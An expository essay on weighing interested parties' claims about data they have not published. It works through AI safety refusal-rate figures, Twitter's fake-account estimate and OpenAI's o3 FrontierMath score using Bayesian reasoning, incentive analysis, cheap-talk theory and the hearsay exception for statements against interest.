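# Judging what an interested party says about data it has not published

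## The problem and the concepts it needs

Companies, research sponsors and laboratories often make public statements about data that only they hold. A drug maker summarises a trial, a factory reports its own emissions, and an AI developer gives a new model's score on an internal test. The audience must decide how much to believe without seeing the data, and the party making the statement usually benefits from being believed. Economists have studied when firms disclose bad news, philosophers have studied when it is reasonable to believe what another person says, and the people who check clinical trials and pollution records have learned a good deal about how such statements go wrong. The problem now also arises in AI, where developers run many of the safety tests on their own models.

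Suppose an AI company announces that the safeguards on its new chatbot blocked 98% of harmful requests in internal tests, but says it cannot release the test set because attackers could copy the phrasings in it. Such claims are common. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its usage policy, in English-only tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" as a typical safety claim, and lists what developers tend to leave out when they make one: the prompts, the instructions given to the people who rated the answers, and the reason for the pass mark.

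The company's announcement is a self-report, meaning a party's statement about its own data, conduct or product. The company is an interested party because it gains or loses depending on whether others believe the claim. If they do, customers may sign up and a regulator may leave it alone. The prompts, the chatbot's replies and the grades are withheld data, meaning data that the reporter holds, or says it holds, and does not let the audience see. The definition includes "says it holds" because an outsider cannot tell at first whether the data exist. These terms do not imply wrongdoing. The company may be right about the 98% score, and it may have a good reason for keeping the prompts back. But Evaluation Cards, a project that documents the evidence behind AI test scores, calls any such score "a claim, not an audited fact" in its guide for policymakers, and that description applies to the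 98% until somebody else has examined the data.

### What "unverifiable" means

Calling an interested party's claim about its unpublished data "unverifiable" is useful only if we specify who cannot verify it, what access they have, and at what date.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. By this definition, verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on who is checking. Their examples include a user who wants to know whether a translation service keeps documents private, a regulator tracing the cause of an accident, and an academic who lacks the computing power of industry. For the 98% figure, a user can get a rough impression by typing in a few harmful requests. An academic can write a thousand requests of her own and get a real measurement,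 though on a different test. A regulator with the power to demand the prompts and logs could check the figure directly.

A customer may have a product without having permission to examine it. Ho and Martin describe a law school that licensed an AI product under terms forbidding any "test or review" of the system, although the school employed experts in AI governance. Access can also be limited to certain people. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish evidence that a developer can publish, evidence it can show only to reviewers under confidentiality, and evidence it cannot show even to them.

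The date matters because evidence can be lost or changed over time. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026), an audit of a test for AI models that interpret medical images, reserves the label "unverifiable" for claims where somebody failed to keep a necessary identity, configuration or source, which can't be recovered later even if everyone cooperates. Test sets also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the document in which an AI developer reports evaluations of a model, usually at release) gives older models different scores from those in earlier cards, which the company attributes to "routine evaluation updates". An inspector who arrived a year after the invented company's announcement might therefore receive a test set with the same name but different contents.

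Failing to verify a claim does not refute it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 published claims that a compressed AI model performs about as well as the original. It calls none of them false and describes several as very probably correct, even though the evaluations behind them could not support them. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, audited 61 claims from 16 public documents and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information that came with them. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims from model documentation and evaluation reports and found that 38.1% were well supported, compared with 26.3% of the safety claims. The two studies used different scales, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, and neither measures how many of the claims are false.

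### Four ways a claim can mislead

Suppose the 98% figure does leave the public with a false belief. The company may have invented the data, selected them, described them misleadingly, or made an honest mistake. A check that detects one of these can miss the other three.

Invention is the crudest form of deception: the company ran no test, or ran one and changed the results. An outsider can expose it by checking what real work leaves behind, such as dated logs, raw replies from the chatbot, and the staff who wrote the prompts. Repeating the test is a weaker check than it looks, because an invented figure can be close to the truth by luck, and an honest figure can fail to repeat for innocent reasons.

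Selective reporting means publishing some results, analyses or test runs and leaving out others because of what they show. The company did this when it tried five test sets, got results between 81% and 98%, and announced the best. The announced result is real, so an inspector who went through the logs of that run would find nothing wrong with them. She needs a list of all the runs, preferably one made before the results came in. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what reports on AI evaluations should contain, warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead when the reporting is selective or obscure, and that developers have a vested interest in favourable results.

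A company can also publish everything it measured and still mislead by how it words the results. For example, it might test only single messages in English but announce results for "harmful requests" in general. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask three questions about such statements: what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main case is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have read it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning, which the test largely cannot show.

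Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the meaning of a result can depend on a phrase describing the test. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests when testers reached it directly, and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message) told it how to handle such requests. Anthropic published both figures, but a company that published only the second and didn't mention the system prompt would have misled its readers, even though the figure was accurate. Readers can catch this kind of omission by carefully comparing the announcement with a description of the test, often without access to the data, so this is usually the easiest check.

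The remaining possibility is sincere error, where the company believes its 98% and is wrong. Its grading software might score any reply that opens with an apology as blocked, even if the reply then gives the instructions. Questioning honest staff will only confirm that they believe what they say, so somebody has to measure again with different tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for inviting outsiders to test its models. Statistical strength doesn't help either. The rules of the radiology audit required removing even a result with a small p-value (one that chance alone would seldom produce) if the experiment had not made the comparison that the report described.

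Interest also affects honest mistakes. A team that hoped for 95% will look for a bug if it gets 70%, but may well not if it gets 98%, so the errors that remain tend to make the results look better. A reader who suspects only lying will miss these errors, along with most of the problems caused by selection and wording.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Often the reader cannot make any of these checks on the day the claim appears, and can only decide how strongly to believe it. Probability theory has a rule for how a report should change the strength of that belief.

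A child who wants her bedtime story says she has brushed her teeth. Her father did not see it, but he knows from earlier evenings that she brushes on three out of four. His prior, the probability he gives to the claim before he hears the report, is therefore 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. He got it from a base rate, which is how often claims of the same kind, from similar reporters, have held up when somebody checked.

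Next he asks how much her saying so ought to move him. When she has brushed, she always says so. When she has not, she says so half the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, so here it is 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. Bayes' rule in its odds form combines the two numbers:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

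Multiplying odds of 3 to 1 by 2 gives odds of 6 to 1. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* divided by *a* + *b*, so the probability is about 86%. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 40 evenings, she brushes on 30 and says so each time, and she also says she brushed on 5 of the other 10. He hears "yes" on 35 evenings, and it is true on 30 of them.

Now suppose he promises her a second story if her teeth are clean, and she starts to say yes every evening. The likelihood ratio drops to 1, and his estimate returns to 75%. She may brush as often as before, but her answer is no longer evidence that she did. An incentive weakens a report as evidence by making the report more likely when the claim is false.

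He can also feel the toothbrush. If it is always wet when she has brushed, and wet one time in five on the evenings when she fibs, then a wet brush has a likelihood ratio of 5. Under the old arrangement of one story, it raises the odds that she brushed from 6 to 1 to 30 to 1, or about 97%. The one-in-five rate has to come from evenings when she fibbed, because a child who fibs may also think of wetting the brush. Two pieces of evidence from the same interested party are seldom as good as two independent ones.

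The arithmetic for the 98% claim works the same way, with numbers that are much harder to come by.

### Why believing everything and dismissing everything both fail

The reader could avoid all this by believing whatever the company reports, which amounts to treating the likelihood ratio as infinite, or by ignoring the report, which amounts to setting the ratio at exactly 1.

Believing every claim rewards false ones. If the public accepts any company's announcement of a 98% figure, a company with poor safeguards can announce it too and save the cost of building good ones. Its careful rival gets nothing for the extra expense. Brundage and colleagues fear this kind of "race to the bottom", in which developers who cannot prove their claims to one another cut corners on safety to stay competitive. The policy also undermines itself, because false reports become more common when people believe reports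 readily.

Dismissing everything the company says about itself may be good enough for someone with little at stake, but it discards information that nobody outside can find out alone, such as how often the company's filters failed last month. It also discards findings that are unwelcome to the company, which it has little reason to make up. For example, Anthropic wrote that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". A company that gets no credit for honest measurements also has less reason to make them.

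Dismissing a report can also easily turn into disbelieving it. Ignoring the report leaves the reader's prior unchanged, whereas thinking the claim less likely because the company made it requires a likelihood ratio below 1, and an argument for that ratio. Brundage and colleagues warn that where claims are mostly uncheckable, people drift into "blind trust or blind rejection", and they ask instead for confidence in proportion to the evidence.

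A stricter rule survives these objections because it concerns action. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that if even confidential reviewers cannot see the evidence for a safety claim, a scientific paper may include the claim as context but not as grounds for calling a model safe enough to release. An editor or regulator can apply this rule while thinking the claim is probably true. The rule puts the burden of secrecy on the party that chose it, but it can sometimes delay a product that was safe.

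### The order of work

Judging the claim starts with its wording, since nobody can put a probability on "blocked 98%" without knowing what counted as a request and what counted as blocked. The reader then considers what the company gains if people believe the claim and what it loses if someone shows the claim to be misleading. The refusal to release the test set is also evidence, but the reader has to judge how much it reveals, because honest and dishonest companies both have reasons to refuse. Next, the reader corrects for selection by asking how many other results the company could have announced. Only then does the reader set a degree of belief, which helps to show whether a check is worth doing. The check might be a test of the public product, a partial release of the data, or an outside assessor's examination of the non-public evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends outside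 assessment over letting companies continue "grading their own homework".

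## Establishing what exactly is claimed

The company's statement that its safeguards blocked 98% of harmful requests is worded too vaguely to check, even for an inspector with full access to the company's files. The number only makes it sound precise. Nine items usually need to be settled before such a claim can be checked.

| Item | What to ask about the 98% claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | What did the company count: requests that a filter stopped, replies in which the chatbot refused, or replies that graders found harmless? |
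| Denominator | 98% of how many requests, and did the company drop any before dividing? |
| Population | Which languages, subjects and kinds of user do the test requests stand for? |
| Version | Did the company test the chatbot that customers use, or an earlier or internal one? |
| Test conditions | Which filters and standing instructions were active, and how many attempts did each tester get? |
| Number of runs | Did the company run the test once or several times, and is 98% the average or the best result? |
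| Grader | Who or what judged the replies, by what rule, and how often did a second grader agree? |
| Comparison | Is 98% better than the previous version or a rival, and did both take the same test? |
| Date | When did the company run the test, and when did it publish the figure? |

If the company answers all nine, its announcement might read: "On 3 March, version 2.1 of the chatbot refused 1,960 of 2,000 harmful requests with the consumer site's filters on. Company staff wrote the requests, each a single English message, and sent each one once. The replies were graded by software, whose grades matched those of human graders on 95 of a sample of 100. The previous version refused 1,900 of the same requests." Somebody with access could now disprove this claim if it were false. If the company will not fill in an item, the reader writes "not stated" beside it.

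The raw count behind a percentage is worth asking for even when everything else is clear. If 98% means 49 requests blocked out of 50, safeguards that actually let through one request in ten would do at least that well by luck in about one test out of 30. With 1,960 blocked out of 2,000, such a lucky result is practically impossible. Repeated runs also reduce the effect of luck, but a company that makes several can announce the best one, which requires a separate correction.

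A record of what a company claimed may need to include the hour as well as the date. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the launch page. On one test, the page listed a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m., and later 83%. An advance draft for journalists listed Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, while the live page listed 99.99%. OpenAI said that adjustments between draft and final version were normal, which may well be true. But two people who quoted different scores from the page could both have been right, so saving a copy with the date and time is useful.

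### The least favourable reading

Once the gaps are visible, a reader can judge how much they matter by working out the least favourable state of affairs in which the sentence would still be literally true.

Every word of the 98% announcement could be true even if the test was small and easy to pass. Staff might have written 50 requests, nearly all of them blunt, and the chatbot might have blocked 49. People who rephrase a request or ask again might usually get what they want. The filters might also run only on the consumer site, although most of the chatbot's traffic comes through other companies' apps.

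None of this shows that the bleak picture is what happened. The reader is assuming that the company is honest and asking only how much its statement leaves open. Where the reader's first impression was better than the bleak picture, the reader had assumed something without evidence. The company could settle most of these assumptions with a one-line answer, such as how the chatbot did when testers rephrased the requests it had refused. Sometimes the reader doesn't need to ask. A school that only wants to stop its pupils' blunt requests may find even the bleak version good enough.

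Whether a higher or lower score would be unfavourable depends on the claim. A company may report a low score to show that its model lacks a dangerous skill. The unfavourable possibility is then that the model could have scored much higher with better instructions, more time or more attempts.

Any short sentence looks weak when examined this way, and no company can fit nine qualifications into a headline, so a headline that looks weak is not evidence of bad faith. It matters more whether readers who look for the qualifications can find them in the supporting documents.

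### What AI developers' documents contain and omit

Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 12 makers of AI models and found that only 21% were directly verifiable. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field rubric for reproducibility and presented the audit at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation. A developer can fix the first two with little effort by writing more carefully, but fixing the third requires sharing that context.

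The 21% is a rough figure. It amounts to about 13 of the 61 claims, and even if those 61 were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The claims come from only 16 documents, so one vague document can affect several of them. Deciding whether a sentence is ambiguous also takes judgement, and the study has a single author. Chaudhury calls it a proof of concept. Mahule's larger study adds some support on safety claims in particular, since 28.1% of them were unsubstantiated, compared with 20.1% of all claims.

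*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison of three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers the tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and compares each test's write-up with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three authors had helped to write. STREAM asks for much the same information as the nine items above, plus an example question, a statement of which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and any disagreement over what the results mean. Where a company withheld a detail for security reasons, its report still got credit if an outside party had vouched for that detail.

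Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no single report came close to that number. The best write-up of a test in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The reports also left out different information. For a virology test, Google gave the margin of error for its model's score but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the margin of error. No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how testers got the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

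Readers can misjudge a score if they don't know how the test was run. On the virology test, OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick a single correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. When it ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so the difference doesn't imply that anyone hid anything. But a reader who saw the two equal scores without the format would have missed a real improvement at solving problems in a virology laboratory, a potentially dangerous skill.

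Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry probably did worse at the time. The study covers only one kind of risk and one kind of test. Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their ratings. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the reports of 2026 may well look better.

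Critics of these reports also complain that companies publish scores and declare a model safe enough but seldom explain how they got from one to the other. The reports support this complaint, since they do not state what result would have changed the conclusion. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which reviewed eight AI companies, gives another reason for it. Anthropic had run a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, compared with people who had only the internet. It set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times the internet group's performance. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether the scale went above 100%. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model stayed under a sensible limit or under one it could never have reached.

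The need for secrecy explains some of these omissions, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, but not the failure to give the range of a scale. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger. The same weak evidence would have been a poor reason to switch them off.

### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

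In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion and waived the usual inspection of the company's books. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was on hold until he saw support for the calculation that fake accounts were "less than 5 percent of users". Twitter's annual report had made a narrower claim. According to the company's court reply to Musk (Twitter, 2022), it had reviewed a sample of accounts and estimated that false or spam accounts averaged fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) in the last quarter of 2021. That term covers accounts that logged in, or were identified in some other way, on a given day.

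Most of the nine items have an answer, though not all in one place. Twitter sampled about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter. In a June 2022 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, Twitter (2022) said that several trained reviewers judged each account independently, using private as well as public data. It said they counted an account as false or spam if it broke any of the company's rules on spam and manipulation. Someone with three accounts counted as three users. Once Twitter identified an account as spam, it no longer counted that account, so the 5% describes the fakes that its filters had missed. The company told the regulator that it had left the finer details of the review out of its filings because it did not think those details mattered to investors.

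Musk objected that 100 accounts a day was a tiny fraction of the platform. This was the weaker part of his case, because if about 5% of accounts are fake, a random sample of 9,000 will usually give a figure within half a percentage point of the truth, however many accounts there are. A larger sample would not have corrected the reviewers' mistakes, since a well-disguised fake can fool several people in a row. Twitter warned in its annual report that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the actual number could be higher.

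On the least favourable reading, far more than 5% of the daily accounts were fake and Twitter's reviewers honestly failed to notice. The sentence would still be true, because it reported an estimate. Twitter relied on this distinction in court, denying that it had ever "represented" the share to be under 5% and saying that it had only estimated this. The estimate gave a buyer evidence about the actual share, but no guarantee.

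Much of the public argument was about a different denominator. Suppose 100 accounts log in in one day, and 30 of them post while 70 only read. If four accounts are fake and all four post, 4% of the daily accounts are fake, but 13% of the accounts that anyone can see are fake. Twitter could truthfully report the first figure while its users experienced the second. Years later, when former Twitter shareholders sued Musk over his tweets, a lawyer suggested that he was using the wrong denominator. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026), he replied, "I'm using the number that people can experience." He had also testified that he knew most mDAU left no visible trace.

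When Musk tried to cancel the purchase in July 2022, he called the true share of fake accounts "wildly higher" than 5%, but documents from two data firms he had hired put it at 5.3% and 11%, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022). Duffy and Fung's *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter* reported that Cyabra, the firm behind the 11% estimate, had measured the share among all Twitter users and could not produce a figure for mDAU. Its estimate therefore neither confirmed nor refuted Twitter's.

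Denominators can also change while the headline percentage stays the same. When Twitter first prepared to sell shares to the public, it put false or spam accounts at "less than 5%" of its monthly users, as Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake* recorded. The same percentage in 2022 was a share of daily users, so the matching figures did not show that nothing had changed. The daily count also contained an error. From 2019 to 2021, Twitter counted linked accounts as active whenever their owner used the main one. Twitter put the excess at under 1% of the daily count for each quarter it could recalculate, too little to change the 5% figure much, but it no longer had the data to recalculate the earlier quarters.

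Musk completed the purchase at the original price, so the trial over the merger never took place. In the shareholders' case, a jury found in 2026 that two of his tweets were false. The judge upheld the verdict on the first because the deal had never been on hold. The second tweet had put the number of bots far above Twitter's figure, and the judge set aside that verdict because the shareholders had not shown that the tweet caused them a loss. The litigation never produced an agreed figure for the share of fake accounts.

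### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model designed to reason at length before it answers. The company announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that "all offerings out there" scored under 2%, while OpenAI was getting over 25% "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.

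OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the released model and got around 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, wrote that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated, and many readers would have drawn the same conclusion. But the two figures describe different things:

- **Version.** OpenAI had tuned the public model "for chat/product use", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025). The December score came from an internal version.
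- **Computing effort.** The December model had more computing power behind it. OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's.
- **Problem set.** Epoch used an updated edition of FrontierMath, as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* noted, and its testing setup probably differed too.

All of these changed together, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each one contributed. Separate evidence suggests that the version mattered. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

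A listener in December could have told from Chen's wording that the result came from an internal version using a lot of computing, because he used the word "aggressive" and contrasted "offerings out there" with what OpenAI itself was seeing. On an unfavourable reading, a model nobody could buy, running at a cost few customers would pay, had solved a quarter of the problems. The comparison was also looser than it sounded, because it set an internal system against rivals' products on general sale.

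Listeners could not tell from Chen's words who controlled the test. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for it before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. Even then, Epoch announced the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about these arrangements, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

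OpenAI's access does not show that it trained o3 on the problems, but the least favourable reading of o3's score has to include that possibility. A model trained on the solutions could score well without much mathematical ability. Epoch responded with a further set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Even a fully specified score on a secret test can be hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that people who cannot see the problems do not know how many were unexpectedly easy for an AI. A jump from 30% to 60% could mean that a model has begun to reason like a researcher, or only that it has solved the rest of the easy problems.

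Both o3 scores are now out of date. According to Crouse, newer OpenAI models were already outperforming o3 in April 2025. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems in the current set, 43 of them in the hardest tier. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the corrected set with o3's 25% would again be comparing different models on different problems.

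## Working out what the reporter gains or loses

Once a claim is specific enough to be true or false, the reader can ask what the company would gain by making it falsely. Saying that the company wants to sell chatbots is too general to help. The company would gain if particular people acted differently because they believed the 98% figure, and it may lose something if one of them finds out that the figure is wrong.

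### Mapping the incentives

Suppose the safeguards block 85% of harmful requests, and the company knows this and is deciding whether to announce 98%. These figures are invented.

| Audience | What it does if it believes 98% instead of 85% | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Sign contracts that would have gone to a rival | $6 million |
| Investors | Accept a smaller share of the company for the same money | $3 million |
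| Regulator | Puts off an inspection | $1 million |

The false figure would bring in $10 million more than the true one. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that somebody will expose it, and that exposure would cost the company $40 million in refunds, fines and lost customers. On average, the false claim pays if

extra gain from being believed > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, so a company that gains $10 million by lying expects to end up $6 million ahead. If the chance of exposure were above 25%, it would expect to lose money. The gain also depends on how far the claim is from the truth. A company whose safeguards really blocked 97% would gain very little by claiming 98%, so even a small expected penalty should deter it.

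Outsiders can't accurately estimate what the reporter gains or loses, but they can often tell which is larger. It helps to ask who else could discover the truth, and how soon. When OpenAI previewed o3, it could expect outsiders to test the public version within months, as Epoch AI then did. But outsiders could test the internal version behind the 25.2% score only if OpenAI let them.

Selective reporting usually carries a smaller expected penalty than invention. If the company ran five tests and announced only the best result, it might still gain $10 million, but few people would know about the other four tests, and the company could say that it never claimed to have run only one. With a 5% chance of exposure and a cost of $10 million if exposed, the expected penalty is $500,000. So even if no sensible company would risk inventing a result, a sensible company might still report selectively.

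The people who decide what to announce may also have different incentives from the company as a whole. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have left before anyone shows that the claim is false. A start-up that will run out of money before it can be fined has little to fear from a fine, whereas a company with many products risks losing its customers' trust in all of them. If the company pays an outside assessor, the table needs a row for the assessor too.

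The company's incentive lowers the likelihood ratio, as the promise of a second bedtime story did for the child's answer about her teeth. But it doesn't show that the company lied, because a company that really blocked 98% has just as much reason to announce it.

### Cheap talk

Even if nobody could ever expose the claim as false, making the expected penalty zero, the company's words could still carry some information. Economists call messages that can be sent without penalty and that nobody can check "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that it can be informative. In their model, a sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects both of them. The sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in, and these ranges become fewer and wider as the two parties' interests diverge.

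Suppose the quality of the chatbot's safeguards is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A customer wants to rely on the safeguards exactly as much as their quality justifies. The company wants the customer to rely on them 10 points more than that. It doesn't want any more reliance than this, because a customer who trusts weak safeguards too much may cause a public disaster that also damages the company.

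Exact numbers would not work as messages. If the customer believed them, a company with a quality of 50 would say 60. The customer would learn to subtract 10, the company would start saying 70, and soon the numbers would mean nothing.

Two vague words can work, however. Suppose companies say "weak" when their quality is below 30 and "strong" when it is above. Customers who hear "weak" assume the middle of that range, 15, and customers who hear "strong" assume 65. A company with a quality of 20 wants customers to assume 30. Saying "weak" makes their estimate 15 points too low, but saying "strong" would make it 35 points too high, so the company does better by telling the truth. The boundary is at 30 because a company with a quality of exactly 30 wants customers to assume 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65.

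If the company wanted only 2 points of extra reliance, up to five grades could work. If it wanted 25 points or more, no grades could work, because companies with poor safeguards would also say "strong" and customers would learn to ignore the word.

Many sellers are in a worse position than the company in this example. If a seller always wants the customer to buy more, however bad the product is, it never loses by being believed too much, so its cheap talk tells the customer nothing. It therefore helps to ask whether the company would suffer if people believed it too much. The model also assumes that both sides know how far their interests diverge, but real customers can only guess. Nor does the model guarantee that talk will be informative. If customers ignore everything the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and customers are then right to ignore them.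 The theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof.

Most company announcements would cost the company something to falsify. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended the model by letting the sender also use messages that are costly to falsify. For example, a company might praise its safeguards in a press release and also sign a contract promising refunds if they block less than 95% of harmful requests. The contract is better evidence, because a company with poor safeguards would expect to pay refunds. In Kartik's model, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk as the cost of misreporting shrinks towards zero, so a token fine adds very little.

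### Statements against interest

Most people would find the company easier to believe if it announced that its safeguards had blocked only 60% of harmful requests than if it announced 98%, because a company is unlikely to invent a figure that drives customers away.

American courts reason in a similar way. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. The federal exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and a report from the New Jersey Courts contrasts this condition with the state's own rule. In a criminal case, a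 statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

The rule protects against lies better than against mistakes, because people can believe false and damaging things about themselves. The Supreme Court narrowed it further in *Williamson v. United States* (1994, available from FindLaw). A man caught with cocaine in his car had told an agent that it belonged to Williamson, and later refused to testify. The Court accepted that even fairly dishonest people seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But it held that this reasoning covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, and blaming somebody else may help him. Similarly, if a company admits that its filters failed in Spanish and adds that they worked in every other language, the admission is no reason to believe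 the claim about the other languages.

The inference fails when the speaker's real interest differs from the apparent one. The committee that drafted the rule warned, in notes reproduced by Justia, that a suspect in custody who admits guilt and names an accomplice may be trying to win favour with the authorities. A company that knows a regulator is about to publish its failures has a similar reason to admit them first.

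A confession can also hide something worse. A company that expects some of its failures to be discovered may admit to missing 5% of harmful requests when it missed 15%. This admission makes the company look worse than claiming to have missed none would, but better than the truth would.

### Impressing investors while reassuring regulators

An AI company's real interest is especially hard to identify because the company may want investors to think a model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. A report that its model can break into computer networks, for example, could impress investors but worry regulators.

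In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because AI was helping with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Faster progress is good news for potential buyers of those shares, though it could alarm people who worry about losing control of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also recently called for AI development to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that critics found the company's position contradictory.

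People who regard alarming reports as promotion can point out that such reports often do the company very little harm. A warning that AI may soon do most AI research also suggests to investors that the company is ahead of its rivals. Because the danger is in the future, nobody can yet show that the warning was false. Issuing the warning makes the company look responsible, and if strict rules follow, a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor. Withholding the evidence also fits this reading, since the public hears an impressive conclusion and cannot check it.

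On the other hand, a company that only wanted to impress investors could publish test scores and sales figures without mentioning danger. Warnings encourage inspections and rules that would bind the company itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI labs should have to track and publicly report how much AI is speeding up AI development. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and an AI company has good reasons not to annoy either of them. Companies can also have honest reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

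Both readings can be right about the same report, because an honest warning can also attract investors. The promotion argument does not show that a warning is false, but it removes the reason to give the warning extra trust as a statement against interest, at least when the warning is that a model is powerful. Admissions of incompetence still deserve that extra trust. If a company reports that its filters were off for a week and nobody noticed, investors and regulators will both think less of it, and it is hard to see who would reward it for making this up.

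OpenAI reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Investors may like the increase, while people who worry about losing control of AI may be reassured that the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks. OpenAI also reported a 77% rise in documented work on safety and alignment between January and September, and said readers should not take its reporting as a sign that it intends to pursue full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. None of these figures is clearly against OpenAI's interest, because a figure that disappoints one audience may please another.

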